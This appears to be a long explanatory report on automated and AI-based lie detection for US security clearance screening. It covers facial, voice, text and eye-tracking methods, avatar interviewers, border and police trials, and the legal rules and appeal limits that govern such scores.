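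The best protection is to test a program on people, topics and recordings from a different source, but few researchers do so. Only 24 percent of the text-based models that Loconte and colleagues catalogued had been tested on data from an independent source. Estimated accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in those tests. That loss is modest, but the studies differ greatly, and some of the new data may have come from quite similar sources. Holding back a random part of the same collection for testing is much more common, but it does not reveal the problem because the held-back part contains the same shortcuts.

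### Facial expressions

The courtroom clips also provide some of the most favorable evidence about faces. R&D World reported that people scowled or grimaced with the whole face in 30 percent of the lying clips and 10 percent of the truthful ones. They looked directly at the questioner in 70 percent of the lying clips and 60 percent of the truthful ones, contrary to the popular belief that liars look away. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports that programs using such features were right 60 to 75 percent of the time and that facial features were the most useful. People who watched the clips were right about 62 percent of the time.

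These differences are only modestly useful for telling liars from truthful people. Flagging everyone who scowled would catch 30 percent of the liars and wrongly flag 10 percent of the truthful people. With equal numbers of each, that rule would be right 60 percent of the time. The programs also relied on people to annotate the expressions by hand, so the result does not show that software could have detected them on its own.

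The researchers also could not be certain who was lying. They labeled the clips largely from trial outcomes, for instance treating a convicted defendant's statements as deceptive. Courts make mistakes, and a convicted defendant may still have told the truth in the few seconds a clip lasts. If jurors distrusted defendants who scowled, scowling could have influenced the verdicts and therefore the labels. The software would then have learned partly what makes jurors suspicious.

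Two recent competitions tested programs on faces and voices from other video collections. *SVC 2025* (2025), by the organizers of the first, says that earlier work had mostly improved programs within a single collection without considering other settings or other people. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025), which describes one entry, reports accuracy of 63 percent in the first stage and 60 percent in the second.

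The second competition produced a better result. In *SVC 2026*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave teams four collections to train on: the courtroom clips, two laboratory experiments and an American television game. They used a British comedy game show for the first round of testing. In the final round, the winning program scored 71 percent. It used facial action coding to measure movements such as blinks and raised lip corners, then had a large language model analyze written descriptions of them. DCSA has ruled out both facial action coding and large language models.

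The next two programs scored about 57 percent, which overstates what they could do. The organizers did not publish the proportion of lies in the final test, but the other scores they gave allow a rough estimate of it. By their definitions, the second-placed program correctly flagged lies in fewer than two of every 100 clips, so almost all of its correct answers came from calling truthful clips truthful. At least 56 percent of the clips must therefore have been truthful, and a program that labeled every clip truthful would have scored at least 56 percent. The winner clearly found more lies than the second-placed program, but it scored at most 15 points more than labeling every clip truthful would have.

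One good result among 18 teams is a reason to test the winning method again on new material, especially since the winner of a competition with many entries may have been lucky. Most of the recordings also show people playing games, performing for an audience, or talking about friends and pictures. A person's face may move quite differently on a comedy show than when they are an employee suspected of leaking.

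There is less support for micro-expressions, facial expressions that supposedly appear when someone tries to hide an emotion. The idea comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people leak their feelings when much is at stake. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 survey in which deception researchers thought poorly of leakage as a way to detect lies. The 2017 courtroom study used programs designed to detect micro-expressions, but it combined their results with many other measures and used the same uncertain labels.

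Matsumoto and Hwang (2020), who argue for using nonverbal behavior in checkpoint interviews, acknowledge that an influential 2003 review found few behaviors that separated liars from truth-tellers. But they note that the finding concerned low-stakes lies and people who were suppressing emotion or pain, so higher-stakes lies could still produce clearer signs. Even then, a fleeting look of fear would not show whether the person was lying or afraid of being wrongly accused.

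The critics are largely right about faces. Researchers have found facial movements that were more common among liars in particular collections of videos, and some of what one program learned seems to have carried over to new videos. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on people undergoing security screening, and there is even less evidence for the claim about micro-expressions.

The 2026 competition also included a separate contest to measure people's pulses from video of their faces, using the kind of contactless sensor that DCSA has not excluded. When the test videos came from a collection the teams had partly trained on, the best program was wrong by an average of 3.2 beats per minute. On videos of drivers from a new collection, the same program was wrong by nearly 18 beats, and the best of its rivals by about 11. A camera should do better in an interview room, which is steadier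 than a moving car. But a polygraph scorer compares small changes from one question to the next, and an error of several beats could easily hide them.

### Voices

The term "voice analysis" covers two kinds of research. Vocal-stress tools check the sound of the voice for signs of tension, as a polygraph checks pulse and sweat. Other programs combine many features of speech, such as pitch, pace and pauses, and learn which accompany lies.

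The National Research Council concluded in its 2003 review that the few controlled tests of vocal-stress tools gave little or no scientific basis for using a computer voice stress analyzer in place of the polygraph. These tools also share the polygraph's main weakness, because a truthful person's voice may tremble from fear of not being believed.

Results for the broader kind of program are somewhat better, but hard to attribute to the voice. The people in the courtroom clips used more fillers such as "um" when they were lying. Human judges, unlike the software, did best when they could hear the clips, with or without the picture, but they may have relied on the words. In RAND's experiment, which separated words from pace, speaking pace and the other metadata performed worst. The competition entries combined sound with video, so it is difficult to tell how much the sound contributed.

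Companies have sold voice analysis without showing that it works. The Intercept (2018) reported that AC Global Risk, which offered to assess from people's voices how risky they were, published no research to support its claims and would not say which qualities of a voice it measured. Outsiders therefore could not check whether its method worked.

The criticism that the science is lacking applies most to vocal-stress analysis. It applies less to speech analysis in general, because speech also includes words, and the evidence for analyzing words is stronger. DCSA's exclusion of "vocal analyses" therefore rules out one of the weakest tools. A program that used typed transcripts could avoid the problem of reading stress into a tone of voice.

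### Volunteers who lie on instruction

In most of these experiments the researchers decided who would lie. This let them easily label each statement as truthful or deceptive, but participants do not always follow instructions exactly. Loconte and Kleinberg describe an earlier study in which people wrote truthful or deceptive opinions about friends and then marked what was false. The supposedly truthful texts were 29 percent false, and the deceptive ones only 37 percent. Of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, just 12 percent used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

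Someone who lies because a researcher asks them to has no reason to feel guilty and little to lose. The participants who wrote about events in their lives received $2 and a chance to win £50, whereas an applicant for a security clearance may lose a career. Higher stakes could make liars easier to detect by putting them under more strain, but they could also make truthful people more anxious and so harder to tell from liars. An experiment in which nobody is seriously worried cannot show which effect would be stronger.

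Real cases have the opposite weakness. The speakers in the courtroom clips had a lot to lose, but the researchers could not be sure who was lying. Researchers can usually get either realistic lies or certainty about who is lying, but a security vetting program would need evidence that has both.

The kinds of lies differ as well. Nearly two-thirds of the reports on text concerned made-up accounts, and the most common task was writing fake reviews. A person hiding something from an investigator may only have to leave it out or say no. Polygraph questions call for yes-or-no answers, which contain almost no language for a program to analyze. The program would have to use the interviews before and after the test, or the applicant's written forms, which lawyers or friends may have helped word.

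Finally, about half of the statements in a typical experiment are lies, while lies about espionage are very rare in security screening. The models that Loconte and colleagues studied adapted poorly to unequal numbers of true and false statements. When 90 percent of the statements were of one kind, the models' estimated accuracy was 83.6 percent, lower than the 90 percent a program would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

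## Field trials of automated interviewers, eye tracking and similar systems

Governments have also tried lie detectors in interviews, at borders and in police work. The Pentagon has spent years on two such systems, a computer-generated figure that questions people aloud and a test that tracks their eyes while they read. DCSA did not name either system in its September 2026 exclusions. There is some evidence that people tell a machine things they leave off a form, but much less evidence that either system can identify which applicants are lying.

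### An interviewer on a screen

American intelligence officials have been interested in automated questioning since at least the early 1980s. A CIA transcript from that time shows a conversation between a program and a supposed spy called Joe Hardesty. The program looked for links between Hardesty's behavior and choice of words, and picked out subjects he might be sensitive about. According to a 2025 article by Sternstein that FIE UNDEF reposted, the CIA joked in 1983 that Hardesty, unlike someone under real questioning overseas, could switch the program off.

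NCCA's automated interviewer is a computer avatar in the form of a talking head. Pollina and Barretta (2014) tested it on Army volunteers in *The effectiveness of a national security screening interview*. Gizmodo's *Job Applicants Admit More to a Computer Avatar, Says U.S. Gov’t Study* reported that the volunteers were 120 basic trainees, who went through a mock security-clearance interview about their mental health, drinking, drug use and criminal history.

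The trainees did not know when they volunteered that a machine would question them. Vice's *Robots Are Going to Be Doing National Security Clearance Interviews* describes how the researchers attached electrodes to record heart and skin reactions, explained that the interviewer was a computer avatar, and left each trainee alone with it. The avatar could respond to vocal cues and choose its next question based on the last answer. It followed a branching script, like an automated telephone menu, so it needed no large language model.

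The trainees disclosed significantly more about alcohol and mental health to the avatar than on a questionnaire. There was little difference for drugs and criminal charges. At the end of each topic, the avatar asked whether they wanted to discuss anything else, and more than 10 percent added something.

These results measure how much people disclose, not whether a machine can detect a lie. They also compare the avatar with a form, so they cannot show that it does better than a human interviewer, who could also ask "Is there anything else?" The electrodes may also have increased disclosure, unless the people filling in the questionnaire wore them too. In the 1978 experiment with a fake lie detector, being connected to a machine was enough to make many students confess. The trainees were not applying for anything, so admitting to heavy drinking did not put a clearance at risk.

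People might be franker with a machine because they are less concerned about making a good impression. *It's only a computer* describes an experiment in which participants had health-screening interviews with either an automated figure or one that a person secretly controlled. The researchers separately varied what participants believed they were talking to. Those who thought it was a computer reported less reluctance to disclose things and less effort to make a good impression. But patients usually benefit from telling the truth about their health. An applicant who knows that a security official will read the transcript has less reason to relax, even with nobody else in the room.

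Automation might also improve the polygraph itself. Honts and Amato (2007) found in *Automation of a Screening Polygraph Test Increases Accuracy* that an automated examination was significantly more accurate than one conducted by a human examiner. Bodily reactions to deceptive answers also followed different patterns in the two examinations. If that holds more widely, engineers would need to train a scoring program for an automated interviewer on new recordings made with that interviewer, rather than on charts from human examiners.

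### From mock interviews to a voice agent

The Pentagon's researchers soon wanted the avatar to take measurements as well as ask questions. Martin, Greff and colleagues (2013), including Dean Pollina of NCCA, had already worked on combining an avatar with bodily sensors in *Integrating physiological measurements with Avatars for effective identification technologies*. In 2022 DCSA officials called preliminary results from mock interviews "encouraging" and said that automation could allow longer and more natural conversations. They still considered it an open question whether a machine could conduct an entire security interview.

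Two years later, DCSA's contracting notice *Automated Interview Development (AID)* (2024) described a much more ambitious system. The agency said it intended to pay the University of South Carolina for research that would lead to an interviewing avatar. Software would transcribe both sides of the conversation, identify "deceptive utterances" and classify what the person said by sentiment, emotion (such as anger or disgust) and intent (such as asking a question or giving an opinion). Other equipment would measure blood pressure without touching the person, along with sweating, breathing and the time a pulse takes to travel through the arteries. Engineers would then use machine learning to combine all these data.

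DCSA considered the university the only possible supplier, partly because it had the right equipment and was three blocks away. Other organizations had a week to respond to the first notice. On May 7, less than a month after that notice, DCSA asked industry who could build something similar, according to IC News' *DCSA posts automated interview development sources sought*. In the second notice, DCSA proposed using bodily readings and language analysis to "direct" interviews, and sought experts, including some in large language models, to explore the theory. Neither notice is a contract, and both describe what DCSA wanted, which may differ from what anyone built.

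Using bodily readings to choose interview questions could itself affect the readings. An honest applicant might become tense when the avatar asks about foreign contacts. If the software responds with more questions on that subject, the applicant may grow more tense, and the readings will seem to justify the extra questions.

The university already had Pentagon money for related work. University of South Carolina's *New center to focus on credibility assessment research and projects* announced $1.3 million for thermal and optical cameras from a Defense Department program that buys research equipment. Mark Uline, who leads the center, said that parts of the face change temperature under stress and that these changes can be used to track blood pressure from beat to beat. One of Uline's colleagues measures how long hospital clinicians take to recover from very stressful encounters during their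 shifts, a kind of stress that doesn't come from lying.

#### The argument about bias

DCSA spokesperson Royal Reff defended the agency's voice agent as a way to reduce interviewers' biases. Reff also said in May 2025 that police in the United States and organizations abroad were using such systems, so the agency needed to understand what they could do.

The argument about bias is reasonable, at least for the questioning. A recorded or scripted interviewer can ask everyone the same questions in the same tone, whatever their accent. All the interviewers in RAND's experiment on Snowden were men, which may be why the models worked less well on women.

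But NCCA's researchers also suggested giving avatars distinctive physical features and "culture-specific utterances". Someone would then have to decide which avatar each applicant should meet, and applicants might confide more in some than in others. The scoring program can also be biased even if the interviewer is not, for example if it reads the shorter sentences of a person speaking a second language as a sign of lying. DCSA could test the claim by randomly assigning volunteers to human interviewers or the avatar, then comparing what different groups disclosed and how often the program flagged truthful people in each group.

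#### Volunteers with mental disorders

Renée Cummings, a data scientist and criminal psychologist at the University of Virginia, objected that experiments with a recent prototype had excluded volunteers with mental disorders. The prototype asks about mental health, and real security interviews usually don't exclude people with such disorders. They could find an insistent artificial interviewer more distressing than others do, and an anxiety disorder might also affect the pulse or speech that the software analyzes. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the system is safe for them or how often it would wrongly flag them.

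Reff answered that researchers let volunteers raise concerns after each test and that none had reported psychological or other harm. He said the agency would not use such a system before studying it enough to understand its possible negative consequences. The lack of reported harm is reassuring only about the people the researchers allowed to take part. This evidence also relies on volunteers reporting distress to the team that ran the test, and applicants who need a clearance may be even less willing to complain.

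Bradley Moss, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, wanted a person to watch each interview and be able to stop it and enter the room. Herb Lin, a Stanford security scholar, pointed out that this would protect nobody if the observer approved of abusive questioning. FIE UNDEF's repost describes no case in which DCSA's agent abused a volunteer. The article's examples of harmful conversations come from commercial companion chatbots, which are designed for a very different purpose.

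#### Whether the project continues

DCSA spokesperson Cindy McGovern gave the last clear confirmation in May 2025, when she said development was continuing because of the technology's potential for national security. The September 2026 email excludes large language models and generative AI, which Sternstein explains includes programs that create voiceovers. The current polygraph research therefore could not include a voice agent that depended on either technology, but it could still include a talking head with a branching script and recorded questions, like the one from 2014. DCSA may also have ended the project or continued it outside Modernizing Polygraph.

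### How EyeDetect arrives at a score

EyeDetect, the eye-tracking test that DCSA has evaluated, has no interviewer. The person being tested sits at a screen for about half an hour, reading and answering questions while infrared cameras record their eyes. Converus, the Utah company that makes it, bases the test on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that mental effort widens the pupils.

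The software compares how much the pupils widen on questions about the matter of concern with how much they widen on other questions. A decision model combines this difference with other measurements to produce a "credibility score" from 1 (least credible) to 99. A score of 80 does not by itself mean an 80 percent chance that the person is honest.

Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, gave The Intercept an example of where the theory fails. If someone asks what you were doing exactly a year ago, inventing an answer may be easier than working out the true one. An applicant trying to recall every foreign contact over many years could face the same difficulty. Meijer still thought measuring mental effort was at least an alternative to measuring arousal. A newer version, EyeDetect+, gives up some of that advantage by adding traditional polygraph measures such as heart rate.

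Converus claims 90 percent accuracy for EyeDetect+. If the test were that accurate in screening, for both truthful and deceptive people, it would flag nine of the ten spies in the Council's hypothetical workforce and 999 of the 9,990 innocent employees, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be spies.

#### Results from the maker and from others

Converus bases its case for using EyeDetect outside the laboratory partly on a study of more than 300 people. Russ Warner of Converus told The Intercept that the study had found no significant difference between eye reactions in laboratory and field settings. He also said published research had shown that the test works across ages, sexes, languages and cultures. Similar eye reactions in the two settings would be encouraging, but researchers would have to know which people in the field had lied to establish that the scores there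 were correct.

A member of Converus's own advisory board said in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect because there were still few data and most came from one laboratory. He wanted other researchers to repeat the results first. Converus also has a commercial interest in changing the rules that favor the polygraph. It has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying US agencies, and Warner said it wanted the government to allow other technologies.

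The government's own results are less favorable than the company's. By 2022 researchers had tried the system at the Defense Intelligence Agency on "personnel undergoing specialized training". The budget papers that Biometric Update examined described the results as mixed. That might mean that the test worked on some topics and not others, or that it caught liars but also flagged too many truthful people, so the description is of little help in judging the test.

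Jewell's University of Utah dissertation, *Computerized Screening System*, gives some reason to doubt that pupil measures can replace the polygraph's sensors. Jewell found that they did worse than skin conductance, contrary to expectation. EyeDetect grew out of research at the same university, so hostility towards the method is an unlikely explanation. Jewell also found that a traditional statistical method classified people better than two more computer-intensive ones.

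*Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* (Huckauf, November 2026) suggests that the type of test matters a great deal. In the experiment, people chose a card and then revealed it, concealed it or pretended to have chosen another, while someone else watched. Their pupils widened when they saw the chosen card, even if they were concealing it. But when they lied in reply to spoken questions, their eye movements changed little, and the clearest sign of lying was that they took longer to answer.

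The first result comes from a concealed information test, which security screeners can seldom use. EyeDetect also uses written questions, whereas Huckauf's were spoken, so the second result does not refute the company's claims. But it does mean that success at finding a hidden card is poor evidence that a test can detect whether someone has ever mishandled secrets.

#### Oak Ridge and Texas

After the mixed results, NCCA commissioned the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new decision algorithm. Owning the algorithm would let the government examine how it calculates scores and set its own threshold without depending on the company. The new algorithm might also get more information from the recordings. But if liars' and truthful people's eyes react alike, combining the measurements differently will not tell them apart.

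In February 2024, Texas A&M University announced the next evaluation, in which a team led by Michael Howell, a professor at its Bush School of Government and Public Service, would assess how well EyeDetect judged deceptive and non-deceptive people. The announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Bush School Team Awarded Project to Study Effectiveness of Lie-Detection System* (2024), said that a companion study at Oak Ridge had just ended. DCSA awarded the contract, and the university worked through ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research.

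In the budget papers, the Texas study has a different population from Oak Ridge's and questions relevant to the border with Mexico. Varying both is a sensible way to find out whether a test works on more than one group and subject. People told Biometric Update that the aim was to vary the conditions, and that DCSA's choice of topic did not mean it planned to use the system at the border. Biometric Update calls the study a real-world trial, but the accuracy figures would still depend on how Howell's team knew who was being deceptive.

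DCSA described its methods as rigorous and said it expected to give its findings on eye-tracking systems to officials who would decide about future use. To judge whether the methods were rigorous, outsiders would need to know how many truthful and deceptive people were tested, the threshold used to classify them, and the errors in each group.

### Following the eye-tracking money

Sources disagree about when Congress added its $3 million for eye tracking. Biometric Update gives fiscal 2023, while HigherGov's *Insider Threat*, which summarizes the budget text, gives fiscal 2024. The earlier year fits the contract's timing better. DCSA hired the Texas team in February 2024, a month before Congress passed the 2024 defense appropriation, and fiscal 2023 money would still have been available because Pentagon research funds can be spent over two years. This is only an inference, since DCSA could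 have started the work with other funds.

It is less clear what happened to the eye-tracking research next. DCSA had moved nearly $8 million from the Insider Threat budget line to the account for a data system on trusted personnel. Biometric Update concluded from this that the research was being absorbed into that system, which would eventually combine eye-test scores with other information about each person.

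The budget summaries support part of this account. The fiscal 2025 edition of HigherGov's *Insider Threat* shows a request of zero for the old line, so the money seems to have left it. HigherGov's *Countering Threats Automated Platform* shows a fiscal 2026 request of $5.0 million under the line number that Biometric Update gives for the new account. The line's name matches neither of the two that Biometric Update uses, probably because DCSA has renamed the program.

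But the old budget line funded both NCCA's research, including the eye tracking, and the Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center. Money for the center would naturally move to an account for its data system, so the $8 million may have had little to do with eye tracking. The transfer does not show that anyone plans to put credibility scores into a central database.

The fiscal 2026 papers still included a plan for NCCA to collect EyeDetect data "from one or more field locations" but listed no new money for the project. Biometric Update took this to mean the research was moving into a new phase. An equally simple explanation is that researchers were finishing work Congress had already paid for.

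News reports on the $30.3 million request for fiscal 2027 do not mention eye tracking, and *Media Monitor*'s digest of the MIT Technology Review article says the specific technologies were still unclear. A camera that measures pulse from a distance could also record pupils, and the Defense Innovation Unit's original list of signals for Polygraph+ included pupil size and eye movements, so eye tracking may continue as part of that program. DCSA would have to publish a list of the sensors the request covers to confirm this.

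### Trials at borders and in police stations

Border agencies have tried to combine an interviewing avatar with eye tracking. BORDERS, a research center at the University of Arizona, built a kiosk called AVATAR whose on-screen agent asks questions while cameras, microphones and an eye tracker monitor for unusual behavior. The developers worked with US Customs and Border Protection and later set up a company, Discern Science International, to license the technology, according to Policing Project's *Five-Minute Biometrics Primers*.

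BORDERS tried the kiosk in Nogales, Arizona, at an enrollment center for travelers who want to cross the Mexican border more quickly. To protect the travelers' privacy, BORDERS kept the data anonymous and reported only totals, which makes it difficult to find out later whether a person the kiosk flagged was lying.

In another trial, in Europe, researchers gave security guards false documents and invented life stories, then sent them to be questioned by the AVATAR kiosk and by other trained guards. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2015) reported that the kiosk caught all the impostors and the human questioners caught none. Judging the kiosk's accuracy also requires knowing the share of honest people it flagged, since a machine that flagged everybody would catch every impostor too. Judith Edersheim of Harvard Medical School objected that a person told to act suspiciously may not behave like one who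 is truly afraid, but she thought a system with several sensors might do better than the polygraph.

#### iBorderCtrl

The European Union paid about €4.5 million for a similar project, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travelers would answer questions at home before traveling. An animated border guard, matched to the traveler's gender, ethnicity and language, would appear on the screen while software analyzed the traveler's micro-expressions through the webcam, according to Popular Science's *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing*. Border guards would then do a second check in person. The lie-detecting part came from Silent Talker, a program developed at Manchester Metropolitan University.

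In an early experiment with only 32 volunteers, some of whom the researchers had told to lie, the software was right about three-quarters of the time. If it did as well on real travelers, it would flag about a quarter of the honest ones. The journalist Ludovica Jona tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered every question truthfully. It labeled four of her 16 answers false. Her result is consistent with the experiment, though one person's test cannot establish an error rate.

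The publicly funded project ended in 2019 without producing a lie detector for regular use at the EU's borders. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the release of its documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the release of some but allowed others to stay secret to protect commercial interests. Breyer lost an appeal in 2023.

#### VeriPol

VeriPol, a system used by Spain's National Police, came much closer to routine work. It analyzed only the text of robbery reports and estimated the probability that the complainant had made the robbery up, perhaps to claim insurance. Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 reports filed in 2015 and reported in 2018 that it was right in more than 91 percent of cases, at least 15 percentage points better than police experts on the same reports. More detailed reports were generally more likely to be true.

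These were real reports by people who had reasons to lie, an advantage over most laboratory collections. But officers wrote the reports from what complainants told them, so the program was partly analyzing the officers' wording. An officer who already doubts a story may ask fewer questions and write a shorter report, which the program would then classify as false.

The reliability of VeriPol's flags also depends on the share of reports that are false, which was about half in the training material. If 5 percent of 1,000 new reports were false, and VeriPol were 91 percent accurate on both true and false reports, it would flag about 46 false reports and 86 true ones. Almost two-thirds of the people it flagged would be real victims of robbery.

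In a pilot in June 2017, officers in Murcia and Málaga questioned people whose reports VeriPol had flagged, and closed dozens of cases as false. The pilot shows that VeriPol could help officers decide whom to question, but it is weak evidence that the program is accurate, for the same reason that confessions make the polygraph look more accurate than it is. A frightened victim might also have withdrawn a true report.

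The Spanish news organization Civio reported in 2025 that the police had stopped using VeriPol in October 2024 and had given its lack of validity in court as the reason. VeriPol was used in police stations for several years, while iBorderCtrl never got beyond the pilot stage, but there is no public evidence of how many real liars either system missed.

### Finding out who lied

Field trials can show what laboratory experiments cannot, such as whether a camera works on people wearing glasses and in poor light, whether software can recognize the speech of tired people with strong accents, and whether applicants refuse to talk to an avatar. They also test the system on people who have something to lose.

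A field trial can give a good estimate of the false positive rate for rare offenses even if nobody knows who lied. Suppose an eye test flags 150 of 1,000 applicants on a question about espionage. If officials are confident that no more than ten are spies, at least 140 of those flagged must be innocent, which puts the false positive rate at 14 percent or more. This works because almost everyone is truthful about espionage, so it would not work for a question about past drug use, which many applicants might answer falsely.

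Researchers would learn almost nothing from the same trial about how many spies the test missed, because all of the spies might be among the 850 people who passed. Researchers can plant impostors, as the AVATAR team did, but those people have permission to lie. They can also wait for confessions, but these come mainly from people who fail the test.

A better trial would ask real applicants about things that records can confirm, such as arrests, debts and foreign travel. Researchers would hide the scores from investigators, so that a bad score could not prompt a more thorough search, and would check a random selection of people who had passed as well as those who had failed. They would also need to separate lies from memory lapses, perhaps by counting only events that nobody could plausibly forget. DCSA is well placed to run such a trial because it already searches many of the relevant databases.

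Meijer complained that security agencies buy lie detectors without demanding the kind of evidence expected in medicine, where the results of several controlled trials count for more than individual cases. A trial based on records would partly meet that standard, but it would cover only lies about matters that somebody had recorded, which probably wouldn't include a spy's meeting with a foreign handler.

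## Legal limits and what happens to people who are tested

Pentagon officials are not currently allowed to use eye-tracking scores or the results of automated interviews to screen Americans. But they could start using AI to score ordinary polygraph charts without a new law. Someone who lost access to classified information because of such a score would have little chance of overturning that decision in court.

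### Which rules would govern an AI score

Congress authorized the Pentagon's counterintelligence screening tests in 10 U.S.C. § 1564a. The law mainly covers people whose duties involve top-secret information, special access programs (secret projects with their own access lists) or missions in which a leak could endanger lives. Officials may test them before they start and at random afterwards, but must give them notice, obtain their consent and tell them of their right to consult a lawyer. The law also requires the Pentagon to keep evaluating its polygraph techniques and to research new "analytic methods", which could include AI scoring.

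The Department of Defense instruction that makes the polygraph the only approved tool for screening US persons also requires examiners to analyze charts by the methods NCCA teaches. NCCA could therefore add an AI program to those methods. The program would have to convert its probability into one of the permitted verdicts, such as "significant response", and a quality-control reviewer would still have to examine the data. The under secretary for intelligence and security would probably have to approve the program too, because the department's directive on credibility assessment gives that official authority over new techniques as well as new instruments.

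The instruction sets no minimum accuracy. The under secretary may ask for error rates "within acceptable standards" before approving a tool, but does not have to, and the instruction doesn't define "acceptable".

An unapproved tool might also affect someone during a field test. The rules for such tests call for limits to stop officials from basing decisions on "uncorroborated outcomes", but officials could still use a score that something else appears to confirm, such as a polygraph chart that reflects the same fear as the score.

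It is harder to tell whether the restriction to the polygraph covers programs that analyze words. The restriction applies to technical devices that measure "physiological data or behavioral activity". Speaking in an interview might count as behavioral activity, but it is less clear that filling in a security form does. If filling in a form doesn't count, the restriction would not stop an agency from running a deception classifier on applicants' forms.

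#### The government-wide directives

The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance rules for the whole executive branch, including rules for polygraph tests in *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020). The directive requires agencies to get signed consent before each session, limit questions to set topics, and submit to an NCCA audit every two years. Someone who refuses the test without good reason, or is caught trying to distort the results, may face a further review and lose eligibility for a clearance.

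SEAD 4, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), tells officials how to decide who is eligible for access to classified information or a sensitive position. It lists 13 areas of concern, such as foreign influence and money problems. Officials may not take adverse action under them based on polygraph "technical calls" (readings of the chart) without other significant information, such as an admission. An AI reading of a polygraph chart would presumably count as a technical call. A score from an eye test or a voice analyzer might not, because the protection mentions only the polygraph. If officials ever approved those tools for screening, they would need to extend the protection to cover them.

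SEAD 2 allows polygraph examinations, which record physiological data, to support clearance decisions. Biometric Update reported that, as of 2025, neither SEAD 4 nor SEAD 3, which covers what clearance holders must report about themselves, authorized officials to use physiological or behavioral data as evidence in these decisions. That is right about eye-movement scores and similar measures, but too broad for physiological data in general.

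Eye tests lack explicit authorization, but that does not amount to a ban. SEAD 4 tells officials to consider "all available, reliable information" about a person, and someone could argue that an eye-test score qualifies, though others could dispute its reliability. The Pentagon's own polygraph-only rule prevents it from using one, but the department could rewrite that rule. Biometric Update expected the Director of National Intelligence to issue a new directive first. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* list of policies includes a precedent, SEAD 5, which covers the use of social media posts.

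#### The exemption from the polygraph law

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from giving lie detector tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor § 2006*, the act does not apply to the federal government as an employer, or stop the government from testing defense contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for national defense and security* states that contractors cannot use this exemption to run tests themselves. A defense company that bought an AI lie detector to check its own employees could therefore be breaking the law, even if the Pentagon could lawfully use the same product on the same people. The act also covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices, so a company could not avoid it by replacing the polygraph with a newer device of this kind.

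### What follows an unresolved test

When someone cannot resolve every question on a Pentagon screening test, the examiner's organization must tell them so and send the results to the agency that requested the test. If that agency thinks the results raise a significant question about the person's eligibility, it must offer another examination. If that examination does not resolve the question, the head of the Pentagon organization concerned may open a counterintelligence investigation.

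The head may also suspend the person's access to secrets after finding in writing that continued access poses an unacceptable risk. The suspension cannot be any part of the basis for firing or disciplining the person. The person must receive written notice of the decision and has 30 days to appeal to the head of the same organization, who makes the final decision.

The protection in SEAD 4 is also limited to decisions about whether someone is eligible for a clearance, as Jones explained in July 2026 in *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, a guide from a job board for people with clearances. Access to particular secrets is a separate decision, and the Pentagon may deny that access to someone who is "unable to successfully complete" a polygraph, even if they admitted nothing. An employee could therefore keep a clearance but lose the assignment that required the test. Jones found no federal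 rule that requires a private contractor to keep employing someone in this situation.

Contractors' employees have stronger rights in ordinary clearance cases. Under the Department of Defense directive on those cases, they are entitled to specific reasons, a chance to reply, and a hearing where they may present evidence, bring a lawyer and cross-examine people who gave information against them. But this process does not cover access to special access programs or sensitive compartmented information, which is tightly held intelligence, and the jobs that need such access are the most likely to require a polygraph.

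Few people lost access in the last year for which the Pentagon published outcomes. Jones reported that the Pentagon gave 8,512 counterintelligence screening tests in fiscal 2002, and that 267 people reacted significantly or volunteered substantive information. Officials had cleared 247 of them when the department compiled its report, and the other 20 cases were still open. This supports officials who say that a bad chart only leads to further checks. But the figures leave out the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, and they are more than two decades old.

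Delays in resolving a polygraph case can themselves harm the person tested. The Justice Department's inspector general found that unresolved cases at the FBI took an average of 357 days to resolve in fiscal years 2014–16, and that one took 940. Employees generally kept their access in the meantime, sometimes in breach of the bureau's rules, but applicants with unresolved results received no job offer.

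#### Checking the score

A person who wants to dispute a polygraph result needs to know how the agency reached it. The organization that runs a test must keep the sensor recordings, the questions and the examiner's notes for at least 35 years, but the Pentagon's instruction gives the person tested no right to see them. People can request their files under the Privacy Act, though the government may withhold classified material and some investigative records.

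If they obtained the chart, another examiner could score it by hand. To check an AI score, an expert would also need the version of the program that produced it, the threshold for flagging people, and the program's error rates for people like the one tested. PolyScore's developers would not give even the National Research Council a full account of their program. A government-owned algorithm, such as the one NCCA commissioned for eye tracking, would avoid arguments about a company's trade secrets, but officials could still classify it. At a contractor's hearing, the lawyer could question the examiner who relied on the score, but the examiner might not know why the program produced it.

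Software could also make some results easier to challenge. An examiner may be unable to explain or repeat a judgment made years ago, but the same program run on the same recording should give the same answer. An expert could remove a stretch distorted by a cough and see whether the result changed. This would work only if the agency kept the program and gave the expert access to it.

Because of the 35-year rule, the Pentagon could run old recordings through new software and flag people who passed years ago. Its rules allow the use of polygraph data only for authorized purposes, but do not specifically address rescoring. People tested before such software existed are unlikely to have considered this possibility when they consented.

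### Why courts rarely help

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost a laborer's job at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a security clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Court had to decide whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

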